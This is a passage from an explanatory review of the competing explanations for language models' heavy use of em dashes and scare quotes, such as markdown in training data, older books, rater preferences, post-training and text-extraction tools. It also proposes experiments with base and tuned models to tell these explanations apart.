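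The instruction removed all markdown from every model's output except Claude Haiku 3.5's, which kept a little. Its effect on em dashes varied much more. Claude Opus 4.6 used 98% fewer, while GPT-4.1 used only 14% fewer. In sets of about 10,000 words, GPT-4.1 dropped from roughly 106 dashes to 91, which could be chance.

In a second experiment with four of the models, Freeburg added the sentence "Do not use em dashes" to the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped using them. DeepSeek V3 still used 1.57 per 1,000 words and GPT-4.1 used 3.86. When asked for 5,000-word essays, GPT-4.1 used 6.97 despite the ban.

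### How well the evidence supports the markdown account

The experiment shows that some models have a strong em dash habit, but it is weak evidence of where the habit came from. Commas would presumably survive a ban on markdown too, because the instruction mentions neither commas nor dashes. A model that had learned its em dashes from novels would also keep them. Freeburg would need to count marks with similar uses, such as semicolons and brackets, to show that the em dash is a special case. The paper states that semicolons are less resistant than em dashes but gives no counts. GPT-4.1's failure to obey the explicit ban on em dashes doesn't support the fourth step either, because that instruction named them.

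The models that dropped their em dashes are better evidence of a connection. Claude Opus 4.6 almost stopped using them when told to avoid markdown, even though the instruction didn't mention them. Across the twelve models, those that used more markdown in the free essays also tended to use more em dashes (rank correlation about 0.59). But models from the same company share much of their training, so this is weaker evidence than twelve independent models would provide.

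Such a connection could also form in post-training. A reward for polished answers might encourage bold text and em dashes together. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiments, preference training increased both, and attempts to reduce one usually reduced the other. The request for "flowing prose" may also have changed the essays' style in ways unrelated to markdown.

Freeburg did not count anything in a training corpus, so the first two steps remain assumptions. Mahapatra's counts give them little support. The Pile sample had far more markdown headings than the Dolma sample, but em dashes were only about half as frequent in it. This suggests that a corpus with more markdown need not contain more em dashes to imitate, but it does not refute the hypothesis, which concerns what a model learns from hyphens at boundaries. Freeburg proposes counting how often dashes of every kind mark boundaries in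 major training datasets, which would at least test whether the pattern in the second step exists.

Freeburg's evidence that the tendency exists before post-training comes from comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, and the tuned model wrote none in 9,241. Four dashes are too few to estimate the rate reliably. If dashes occur independently, the 95% Poisson interval for the base model runs from about 0.13 to 1.25 per 1,000 words.

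Even the top of that interval is well below the human average of 3.23. Any model trained on human writing should produce an occasional em dash, so these four are not evidence of a tendency learned from markdown. The comparison suggests that Meta's post-training reduced em dash use, which is more credible because the two tuned Llama models produced none in about 40,000 words. A model family in which post-training increases em dashes would be a better test, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the base versions of their models.

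Freeburg concedes that the account is hard to falsify, because post-training could have amplified the tendency from markdown in a model that uses many em dashes and suppressed it in a model that uses few. Freeburg suggests testing a model trained on very little markdown, such as one trained mostly on books or transcripts of speech, and predicts that it would use few em dashes even before post-training.

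Talkie, the model built on English text from before 1931, comes close to this description but would be a poor test, because old books contain many em dashes and the model would probably imitate them. A fairer test would be to train two small models on the same modern text, with the markdown symbols removed from one copy and the em dashes left in both. If the model trained with markdown used more em dashes in plain essays than the other model did, markdown would be a cause.

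### Older books

Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, notes that GPT-3.5 did not overuse em dashes, but GPT-4o used about ten times as many, and GPT-4.1 used even more. Goedecke suggests that the training data changed in between, as AI companies ran short of good text and began scanning printed books. Court filings show that Anthropic started doing this in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar.

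The scanned books may have been older than the pirated e-books companies had used before. Goedecke cites a study of English punctuation which found that dashes were most common around 1860, at about 0.35% of the word count, compared with 0.25% to 0.275% in recent decades. A model trained on older books would use more dashes.

The effect is too large for this explanation alone. The 1860 rate is 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words, at most 40% above the modern one. Even a model trained only on books from that year would, if it matched them exactly, use dashes at less than a third of GPT-4.1's rate. The difference between 1860 and modern books is also too small to account for a tenfold increase between two models. Models could have picked up the habit from older books, but something else would have had to amplify it.

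Goedecke also acknowledges that OpenAI may have started scanning books before it trained GPT-3.5, and that the pirated collections may already have contained many old, out-of-copyright books. It is also unclear why a model would learn the punctuation of *Moby-Dick*, which has 1,728 em dashes, without learning the rest of its style. A retraining test would compare models trained with and without the older books. If Goedecke is right, the base models should already differ in how often they use em dashes.

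### Human preferences and post-training

Em dashes are common in literary and professionally edited writing, so people who rate a model's answers may see them as a sign of quality. Post-training would then reward answers that contain them. Chambers's *Dash It All! Is AI Em Dash Addiction Real?* quotes a similar explanation from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "a lot of users like em dashes, so we added more em dashes". He also said that there were now too many.

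This is the most direct statement about a cause from anyone at an AI company. It suggests that OpenAI increased its models' use of em dashes on purpose, although Altman did not explain how, and it doesn't cover other companies. It also doesn't explain why users liked em dashes. They may have found the mark elegant, or they may have preferred answers that were better in other ways and happened to contain more dashes. Raters could settle this by comparing pairs of answers that differ only in using em dashes or commas.

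A related theory, which researchers have also proposed for "delve", is that the raters' variety of English favours em dashes. Goedecke tested this on a collection of Nigerian English and found that em dashes made up only 0.022% of words, less than a tenth of the general rate, so the raters' dialect is an unlikely source.

Freeburg argues that a preference for prestigious punctuation cannot explain why models still use em dashes when told not to use markdown. But an instruction to avoid headings and lists doesn't cover punctuation, so a model can follow it and still use em dashes, wherever it learned them. The markdown and prestige accounts are also compatible, since models might learn em dashes from markdown and raters might then favour them.

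Post-training alone may explain the em dashes. Base models would then use them about as often as comparable human writing, and the rate would change only during post-training. The four dashes from the Llama base model fit this explanation at least as well as they fit the markdown one. Large differences between similar models also fit it. Chambers sent five short prompts to 27 models and found no em dashes from any of eight Llama models. Palmyra X4, from the company Writer, also produced none, while its successor, Palmyra X5, used 2.17 per 100 words, the highest rate in the test. But Writer may also have changed its pretraining data between the two versions.

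Mahapatra concludes the opposite, that post-training is not to blame for the typical style of AI writing. The study compared four base models with their tuned versions and found no statistically significant difference in how far 24 features of style departed from the corpus. This is weak evidence that post-training has no effect, because even a large increase was not statistically significant. In one pair, the average ratio of a feature's frequency in the model's text to its frequency in the corpus rose from 8 to 105. The test also combined all 24 features, so it doesn't show what happened to em dashes.

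Mahapatra's em dash counts are hard to reconcile with Freeburg's. Mahapatra reports that most models used em dashes less often than they appear in the Pile, and that GPT-4o Mini used them most, at 129% of the Pile's rate. That would be about 0.5 per 1,000 tokens, but Freeburg measured 4.16 per 1,000 words from the same model. Mahapatra gives the rates as percentages of tokens in some places and per 1,000 words in others, so a unit error may explain the difference.

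The paper usefully points out that people mostly ask models for explanations, so a model's answers should resemble explanatory writing rather than the average of a corpus that also contains code and forum posts. A high rate of em dashes in a model's essays is surprising only if human essays of the same kind have fewer.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
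| Markdown | Pretraining on more markdown leads to more em dashes in plain prose | Removing markdown from the corpus leaves the rate unchanged |
| Older books | The base model uses more em dashes once scanned older books enter the corpus | Removing those books leaves the rate unchanged |
| Prestige | Raters prefer an answer with em dashes to the same answer with commas | Raters show no preference between the two |
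| Post-training alone | Base models use em dashes about as often as comparable human text | A base model trained only on human writing already overuses them |

Altman's statement, the Llama comparison and the preference training by Bhalla and colleagues are good evidence that post-training affects the number of em dashes. The two accounts based on pretraining data are plausible but unproven, because neither Freeburg nor Goedecke changed the data and retrained a model.

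### Explanations from typing and token counts

Some explanations start with how software handles dashes. Keyboards have no em dash key, so many people type two hyphens instead. kvibber (2026) recalls in *em dashes and wordpress* that the blogging software WordPress was already turning these into em dashes in 2003. The blogging platform Medium does the same, and Goedecke mentions reports that its chief executive considers Medium responsible for language models' em dash habit.

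Goedecke objects that this explains only why models write an em dash instead of two hyphens. Someone who types two hyphens is already using a dash, and the software changes only its appearance. The objection is convincing, though automatic conversion still affects any count of em dashes in a corpus.

Maria Sukhareva suggests another explanation, that models use em dashes because they are a shorter way to connect two clauses. Lamba reports in *The Optionality Trap* that she supports this with token counts showing that removing the dash often makes a sentence longer. Goedecke replies that paraphrasing might lengthen any sentence, so the test needs a comparison with sentences that have no dash. A general advantage would also have applied to GPT-3.5, which didn't overuse em dashes. StatsChat (2025) describes Sukhareva's overall view as a compromise in which em dashes come from the training data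 but models also produce too many of them.

The form of the dash is another clue. American publishers who follow the *Chicago Manual of Style* print em dashes without spaces, the Associated Press puts spaces around them, and British writers often use the shorter en dash with spaces. Keleher, in *Your dashes suggest which model you’re copy-pasting from*, counted these forms in answers from 17 models. GPT-5 left out the spaces in 87 of 89 em dashes, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 put spaces around all 62 of its em dashes. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick used only en dashes with spaces.

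If American books were the main source, em dashes without spaces should dominate. They do in GPT-5 but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Keleher also looked for the double and triple hyphens that are common in markdown documents and found none used as dashes. Neither result rules out books or markdown as the source, because post-training could have changed the form of the dash. But the counts show that a model without em dashes may still often use other dashes. Freeburg checked the older Llama models for en dashes and double hyphens and found none, so those models were not using either mark in place of em dashes.

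### Em dashes in public text since 2023

People now publish a lot of text written with the help of language models, and em dashes appear to be spreading with it. *em—ergence of the em—dash* (Czuma, 2026) examined 69,632 papers on medRxiv, a website where health researchers post papers before peer review, and counted how many had at least one em dash in the discussion section. *the em—dash em—beds in Congress* (Czuma, 2026) analysed 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress, counting only em dashes without spaces around them.

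| Year | medRxiv discussions with an em dash | Congressional press releases with an em dash |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.6% | 12.9% |
| 2022 | 4.0% | 12.9% |
| 2023 | 4.4% | 13.4% |
| 2024 | 8.0% | 14.7% |
| 2025 | 20.3% | 24.8% |

Several checks suggest that language models contributed to the increase on medRxiv. Em dashes remained very rare in standard statements about data availability, which authors have little reason to rewrite with AI. In 2025, 32.1% of papers that declared help from AI had an em dash in the discussion section, compared with 19.9% of the others. Czuma only observed a change over time, and so does not claim to have shown what caused it.

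The evidence from Congress is weaker. The 224 offices that published releases in every year nearly doubled their use of em dashes between 2024 and 2025, so new offices alone can't explain the increase. But a new Congress and a new administration also took office in 2025, which may have changed how offices write. The study also failed one of its own quality checks. Press releases often open with a place name and a dash, which the software was supposed to remove. It left the dash in about 5% of the texts, above the plan's limit of 2%. Most of the leftover dashes had spaces around them, so they should have had little effect on the main count. Czuma still treats the interpretation as exploratory.

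Em dash use stayed stable in both sets of documents throughout 2023, although ChatGPT had been available since November 2022. Czuma suggests that researchers and congressional staff adopted the tools slowly. Another possible reason is that ChatGPT originally ran on GPT-3.5, which by Goedecke's account did not overuse em dashes. In the press releases, words typical of language models began to increase in 2023 and 2024, before em dashes did, which gives some support to the second explanation.

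Text written by AI assistants is already reaching the archives that developers use for training. Pew Research Center sampled 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl and found that words, phrases and punctuation typical of AI writing have become more common on the web. A base model trained on recent pages could therefore learn to overuse em dashes from the output of earlier assistants. If its developers found many em dashes before post-training, they couldn't tell whether markdown, old books or an earlier model's rewards had started the habit.

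Tests of its origin therefore need older text. The medRxiv figures suggest that writing from before 2024 is still fairly safe to use in that field, though other kinds of writing may have changed earlier. Investigators also have to check whether an archive preserves the original punctuation. Czuma's first searches of PubMed found no em dashes, and a later audit showed that PubMed keeps typographic punctuation in only about 0.6% of abstracts. A count based on PubMed abstracts would make em dashes seem almost absent from medical writing, even if they were common in the original text.

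## Sarcastic quotation marks: text format or meaning

Scare quotes are harder to count than em dashes, because the same characters also enclose speech and titles. Writers use scare quotes to distance themselves from a word, often sarcastically, so a reader who finds quotation marks around an ordinary word in a model's answer may suspect sarcasm. The model may instead have picked up the habit from training text whose writers used the marks for another purpose. No published study appears to have traced the habit to a training corpus, so this explanation is a hypothesis.

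It isn't clear that models use scare quotes more than people do. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey, reports findings from 2023 that AI text contained more single quotation marks than human text, and fewer dashes, brackets and colons. But the straight single quotation mark is also used as an apostrophe, so contractions and possessives could explain the difference if the counts included apostrophes. The figures are also old, and *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), which compares two generations of models on newspaper-style text, found that the 2025 models' punctuation was much less varied.

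### What quotation marks are for

| Use | Example |
|---|---|
| Speech | "I'm late," said Ana. |
| Naming a word | "Late" has four letters. |
| Title | Ana read "The Dead" on the train. |
| Emphasis | "Fresh" seafood |
| Grouping | Ana has a "read it on the train" approach to homework. |
| Distance (scare quotes) | Ana's "five-minute" call took an hour. |

Printers were using pairs of marks to open and close quoted text by the end of the 18th century, according to Oxford University Press's *Quotes make me shudder*. By the 20th century, writers also used them for technical terms, for words mentioned as words, and to mean "so-called".

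The article divides scare quotes into shudders and sneers. A writer who puts them around "gig" in "gig economy" shudders at a term that other people use. A manager's critic who puts them around "consultants" sneers at the claim that these people are consultants. Some cases could be either, as when a parent writes that a child was "held back" in school.

Real quotations can look like scare quotes too. *'Scare' tactics* (2013), a language column in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes a news article that quoted a single word, "horrified", from a church official who objected to paying for contraceptives. A reader wrote to the editor that the church had not seemed "horrified" by the cover-up of child abuse. Because the word and punctuation are identical in both, a program given only the marked word can't distinguish the article's reported speech from the letter's mockery of it.

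### How readers recognise distance

Suppose someone writes that the "expert" got the date wrong. If the person is a passer-by mistaken for a historian, the marks mean that the word is false. If she is a history professor, they suggest that an expert should have known better. Some linguists therefore treat scare quotes as a criticism of the choice of word, whether or not the word is false. The context has to supply a standard that the word fails to meet. Quotation marks around the professor's surname would make no sense here, because getting a date wrong doesn't make her name inappropriate.

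Annotators should count a pair of quotation marks as scare quotes only if they can say what is wrong with the word in that context. For example, if a model writes that the "train" left at noon, and nothing suggests it wasn't a train, the marks have some other function or none.

The effect of the marks on readers also depends on context. In one experiment, 36 native speakers of English read sentences about, for example, a "generous" lottery winner, with or without the marks. In some versions she had given ten million dollars to cancer research, and in others sixteen cents. The marks slowed people down by about 18% at the phrase that contained them, whatever the context. But in ironic contexts, people read the rest of the sentence about 8% faster with the marks than without them, a difference that was only just statistically significant. They also judged that the marks improved the ironic sentences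 and made the literal ones fit their context less well.

The marks therefore help people recognise irony that the context already supports, but people can also find irony without them. Raue notes in *Scare quotes in name-informing constructions* that "This person is called a wine connoisseur" can be read literally or ironically. Because readers are used to marks that signal distance, they may look for an attitude behind a model's marks even if the model has only reproduced a typing convention.

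### The format explanation

Some writers use quotation marks because italics are unavailable or inconvenient. The newsletter writer goatfury, in *"Scare" Quotes*, recalls learning to type on a Smith-Corona word processor that needed a different printwheel for italics, so quotation marks were the easiest substitute. They were very common in the self-published magazines goatfury worked on in the 1990s, and remained fairly common until the early 2000s. This is one person's recollection, but Oxford University Press also reports that italics have partly replaced quotation marks for unfamiliar terms and words mentioned as words, in part because software made changing fonts easy.

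Writers also use quotation marks to show which words belong together. A commenter on the forum LessWrong describes them as a kind of "semantic brackets" around a phrase. The commenter thinks hyphens between the words would be the official method but finds them hard to read. The commenter also uses quotation marks to remove an unwanted connotation, or to tell readers not to take an imperfect word too literally. The convention can confuse people, and another participant in the discussion had asked why someone would put quotation marks around their own thoughts.

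A model trained on many such posts could learn that a quotation mark often comes before an improvised phrase. It might then put the mark before a similar phrase of its own, even where there is no reason to signal doubt. Next-token training rewards the model for predicting the mark, whatever the writer's reason for typing it.

People may have copied the marks in this way too. Oxford University Press considers several possible origins for the quotation marks on shop signs that advertise "fresh" seafood. One is the telephone directory, whose advertisement templates put phrases such as "Where to Call" in quotation marks. Businesses may have taken the marks for a normal part of an advertisement and used them elsewhere. This origin is also unproven, but it shows how a layout convention could come to look like sarcasm.

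The effort of typing a mark can be a clue to whether a person chose it deliberately. Czuma argues that using an em dash is often a deliberate act for a human writer but "simply another token" for a model. Curly quotation marks likewise take no extra effort for a model to produce, so their presence in its output is not evidence of a deliberate choice.

Some formats even use quotation marks as formatting code. Chatbots often mark emphasis with asterisks or underscores, but Wikipedia's notation uses single quotation marks, as The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* points out. Two on each side of a word make it italic, and three make it bold. Training data taken from the source text of Wikipedia articles, instead of the finished pages, would contain these marks around many words that no editor meant to question.

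### What text extraction removes

Web pages store italics as HTML tags around a word, but quotation marks are ordinary characters in the text. A program that extracts plain text can therefore delete the italics and leave the quotation marks. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) notes that the largest open datasets have used extractors such as jusText, trafilatura and resiliparse, which follow hand-written rules.

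Trafilatura produces plain text by default because its option to keep formatting is off, according to Trafilatura's *Core functions*. Trafilatura's *With Python* explains that this option preserves the tags for bold and italics. The documentation for one function describes the option as useful only with XML output, while the documentation for another says that other kinds of output convert the formatting to markdown. A developer's settings can therefore determine whether an italic word reaches the model plain or with asterisks around it.

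Resiliparse has an option called "preserve_formatting", which is on by default. The name is a little misleading, because Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* includes line breaks, paragraphs, lists and other blocks of text among the things the option preserves, but not italics or bold.

*DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of building training corpora, extracted its text with resiliparse. Earlier datasets had used trafilatura or WET files, the plain-text versions of pages that Common Crawl supplies. The project compared all three on about 900,000 pages. The WET versions were at least twice as long as the others because they included menus, copyright notices and similar material. Resiliparse kept about 10% more text than trafilatura and ran about eight times as fast. The comparison didn't cover punctuation, so it doesn't show how many italics each method lost.

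The choice of extractor also affects which kinds of writing enter the corpus. By default, trafilatura keeps the comments below an article. JusText keeps mainly full sentences, so it might remove short replies. If commenters use quotation marks differently from article writers, the extractor will affect how often each convention appears in the training data.

However, losing italics cannot by itself explain why a model would use too many quotation marks. Suppose the writers of some pages emphasise 100 words, 80 with italics and 20 with quotation marks. After extraction removes the italics, quotation marks are the only emphasis left, but they still mark only 20 words. A model that imitates this text would use quotation marks no more often than the original writers did.

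The explanation therefore needs another step, which might be that post-training rewards answers that emphasise important terms. A model that had mostly seen quotation marks around such terms might then use them for emphasis. But models also learn asterisks from markdown, and many use bold text heavily, so they don't depend on quotation marks for emphasis. The way forum writers use the marks is a more direct explanation, since it would put extra quotation marks into the training text and wouldn't depend on post-training.

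### Straight marks, curly marks and tokens

The shape of a quotation mark might indicate the format of the text it came from. Typeset books normally have curly marks, which differ at the start and end of a quotation, while people typing on a keyboard usually produce straight ones. Some software automatically converts straight marks to curly ones, so not every curly mark on the web comes from an edited text.

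*Wikipedia discussion* (2025), on the blog Erkan's Field Diary, reports that Wikipedia's guide to recognising AI writing lists curly quotation marks and apostrophes as a possible sign. An excerpt in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) warns that signs based on punctuation and formatting may not apply on other websites. Curly marks stand out where most editors type straight ones, but they are normal in word-processor documents.

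If a model learned scare quotes from typed forum posts, its marks would probably be straight. Curly marks would be some evidence against this explanation, although post-training could have changed their shape, as with dashes. A better test would use answers that contain both speech and scare quotes. Straight scare quotes beside curly marks around speech would suggest that the model learned the two uses from different kinds of text. But a model may use one shape throughout an answer, and then the test would show nothing. Investigators also need the model's raw output, since pasting an answer into another program can change the marks.

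Straight and curly quotation marks are different characters, so they normally have different tokens. In UTF-8, a straight double mark takes one byte and a curly one takes three. Byte-pair encoding can merge a mark with a neighbouring space, comma or bracket if the combination is common enough. Straight marks are very frequent in program code, so a vocabulary may contain many such combinations. Counting a single token would miss these combinations, so a count should use the finished text.

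None of these tokens is specific to sarcasm. The quotation marks around "generous" are the same whether the winner gave away millions or cents. A model can still respond differently to the two cases, because its internal activity depends on the surrounding text. Tokenization therefore explains why counting the marks doesn't separate the two uses, but it doesn't show that the model fails to distinguish them.

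### The rival explanation

A model may also use scare quotes because the context calls for distance from a word. If a user asks for a sceptical account of a miracle diet, marks around "detox" express doubt, as they would in a human sceptic's writing. Post-training could have a similar effect when the model writes about itself. The marks in "I 'feel' curious" let it use the ordinary verb without fully claiming to have feelings. Developers might reward such caution or include it in their example answers, but nobody appears to have shown that this training produces the quotation marks.

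Here, "stance" means only whether the context gives a writer a reason to doubt a word or distance themselves from it. If a model uses more quotation marks when there is such a reason, its punctuation depends on stance. Measuring this does not require deciding whether the model has an attitude of its own.

A model could also have learned this use from pretraining. People who write about science put similar marks around verbs of thought and feeling, as in crystals that "know" which shape to grow into. They use the marks because a crystal can't literally know anything, not to be sarcastic. A model trained on many such sentences might use the same marks for an AI that "feels" something, even if no developer encouraged it to.

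What triggers sarcastic quotation marks is a separate question from where the model learned them. The model could have learned to associate them with a stance or with a text format during either pretraining or post-training. For instance, post-training examples written in a forum style might contain many quotation marks.

Both explanations can be true of the same model. It may have learned from forum posts to put quotation marks around phrases in general, and from post-training to use them more often for claims about its own feelings. Removing the forum posts might then reduce the total number of quotation marks, but the model might still use them more often in doubtful contexts than in neutral ones.

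### Separating format from stance

An investigator can separate the two influences by varying each independently. The table below gives invented figures for how many phrases per 1,000 words a model puts in quotation marks when it writes forum posts or articles. Half of the prompts give the model a reason to doubt a term, and half are neutral.

| Prompt | Format matters more | Stance matters more | Stance matters only in forum posts |
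|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post, doubting | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Forum post, neutral | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Article, doubting | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Article, neutral | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average effect of format | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Average effect of stance | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

In the column where format matters more, changing an article into a forum post adds 4 marked phrases per 1,000 words, whether the prompt is doubting or neutral:

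format effect = [(6 − 2) + (5 − 1)] / 2 = 4

Changing a neutral prompt into a doubting one adds only 1:

stance effect = [(6 − 5) + (2 − 1)] / 2 = 1

The next column shows the reverse, with doubt adding 4 and the forum format adding 1. Forum posts written under doubting prompts have a rate of 6 for both models, so an investigator who looked only at those posts could not tell the models apart.

The averages are misleading in the last column. Format and stance each appear to add 2.5, but neither has any effect alone. The model uses more marks only when it writes a forum post and has a reason for doubt. An investigator should therefore report all four rates, not just the averages.

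Detecting small differences also requires a lot of text. Distinguishing a rate of 6 marked phrases per 1,000 words from a rate of 5 would take about 86,000 words from each kind of prompt, or about 170 answers of 500 words each. This assumes that marked phrases occur independently and that the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A real test would need more text because marks tend to cluster, as a writer who has put one term in quotation marks may do so again.

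The rates should include only scare quotes. Forum users often quote each other, so a model imitating them might use more quotation marks to report what somebody else wrote. Counting those marks would exaggerate the effect of format on scare quotes.

### A full test on an open model

The test needs a model with public training data and a base version, such as one of Ai2's OLMo models. The investigator would start by estimating how often the training text uses quotation marks for each purpose. The marks are too common for an exact search, so a random sample from each source is more practical. Two people would sort the marked phrases by the uses listed earlier, without knowing each phrase's source. If they often disagreed about which phrases were scare quotes, differences between sources would mean little.

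For web pages, the investigator should also retrieve the original HTML and compare it with the extracted text. This would show how many words lost their italics and whether any later cleaning changed curly quotation marks to straight ones. It would also test whether forum posts contain more quotation marks for emphasis and grouping than articles do, as the format explanation assumes. If they don't, removing the posts is unlikely to reduce the habit.

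The next step is to vary format and stance in the prompts. A prompt might ask for a forum post or an article about a detox diet, and either give evidence that the diet fails or just describe what people eat on it. The prompts should contain no quotation marks, because a model may copy them. They should also all ask for the same length and avoid words such as "sarcastic", which could produce a caricature. The test should cover several topics, because writers put some terms in quotation marks wherever they use them.

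A base model needs the beginning of a document to continue. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes a suitable design by Alex Reinhart and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They collected 12,000 human texts from various genres, gave models the first 500 words of each and asked them to continue. The rest of each text shows how a person continued from the same point. To study quotation marks, an investigator could choose openings from forums and articles that either question a term or use it neutrally, then compare the continuations from both versions of the model with the human ones.

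Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* reports that the writing of instruction-tuned models differed most from human writing. These models also used some words much more often than people writing in the same genre. Both findings are a reason to compare a base model with its post-trained version, but they don't show that post-training affects quotation marks.

The genre of the test text also matters. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* found that GPT-4o used very few em dashes in newspaper-style text, despite its reputation for overusing them. Its use of quotation marks could also vary by genre, so a result from forum posts and articles might not apply to ordinary chats.

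To examine the case of "feels", the investigator could ask for passages in which a person, a thermostat or an AI system feels something, and count how often the verb has marks around it. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Where the marks should appear | When they should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Forum format | Around the verb for all three, but mainly in forum posts | In the base model |
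| Stance learned in pretraining | For the thermostat and the AI system, but rarely for the person | In the base model |
| Stance learned in post-training | Mainly for the AI system | Mostly after post-training |

If the base model never puts quotation marks around the verb and the post-trained version does so only for the AI system, post-training is the likely cause. The comparison could still miss a tendency that the base model learned but rarely showed, since post-training also teaches the model to write as an AI assistant. Prompting the base model with the opening of an interview with an AI system would partly address this.

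The last step is to retrain, because prompts can show what triggers the marks but not which text taught the model to use them. The simplest version would be to train one small model on the full corpus and another on the same corpus with the forum posts replaced by an equal amount of other text. But removing forum posts also removes a lot of argument and sarcasm. If the second model used fewer scare quotes, the cause could be the loss of that attitude, the loss of the forum format, or both.

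A better version would keep the posts and delete only the quotation marks that the annotators classified as emphasis or grouping. A program trained on their decisions could do this for the whole corpus, although it would mistakenly remove some real scare quotes. If the model fits the column where format matters more, its rate for neutral forum posts should fall from 5 towards 1. Doubting prompts should still add about 1, because the text would still contain scare quotes with a reason behind them.

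A separate training run could test whether the loss of italics contributes to the habit by using the same pages with formatting preserved as markdown. If it does, the new model should put asterisks around some words where the original model used quotation marks. The extracted text would have to be otherwise identical, since a different extractor might also keep different comments or headings.

Each version should go through the same post-training, with several runs to allow for the randomness of training. Outsiders can also run the prompt tests on closed models, but without the corpus and the base version, the results would show only when the model uses the marks, not where it learned them.
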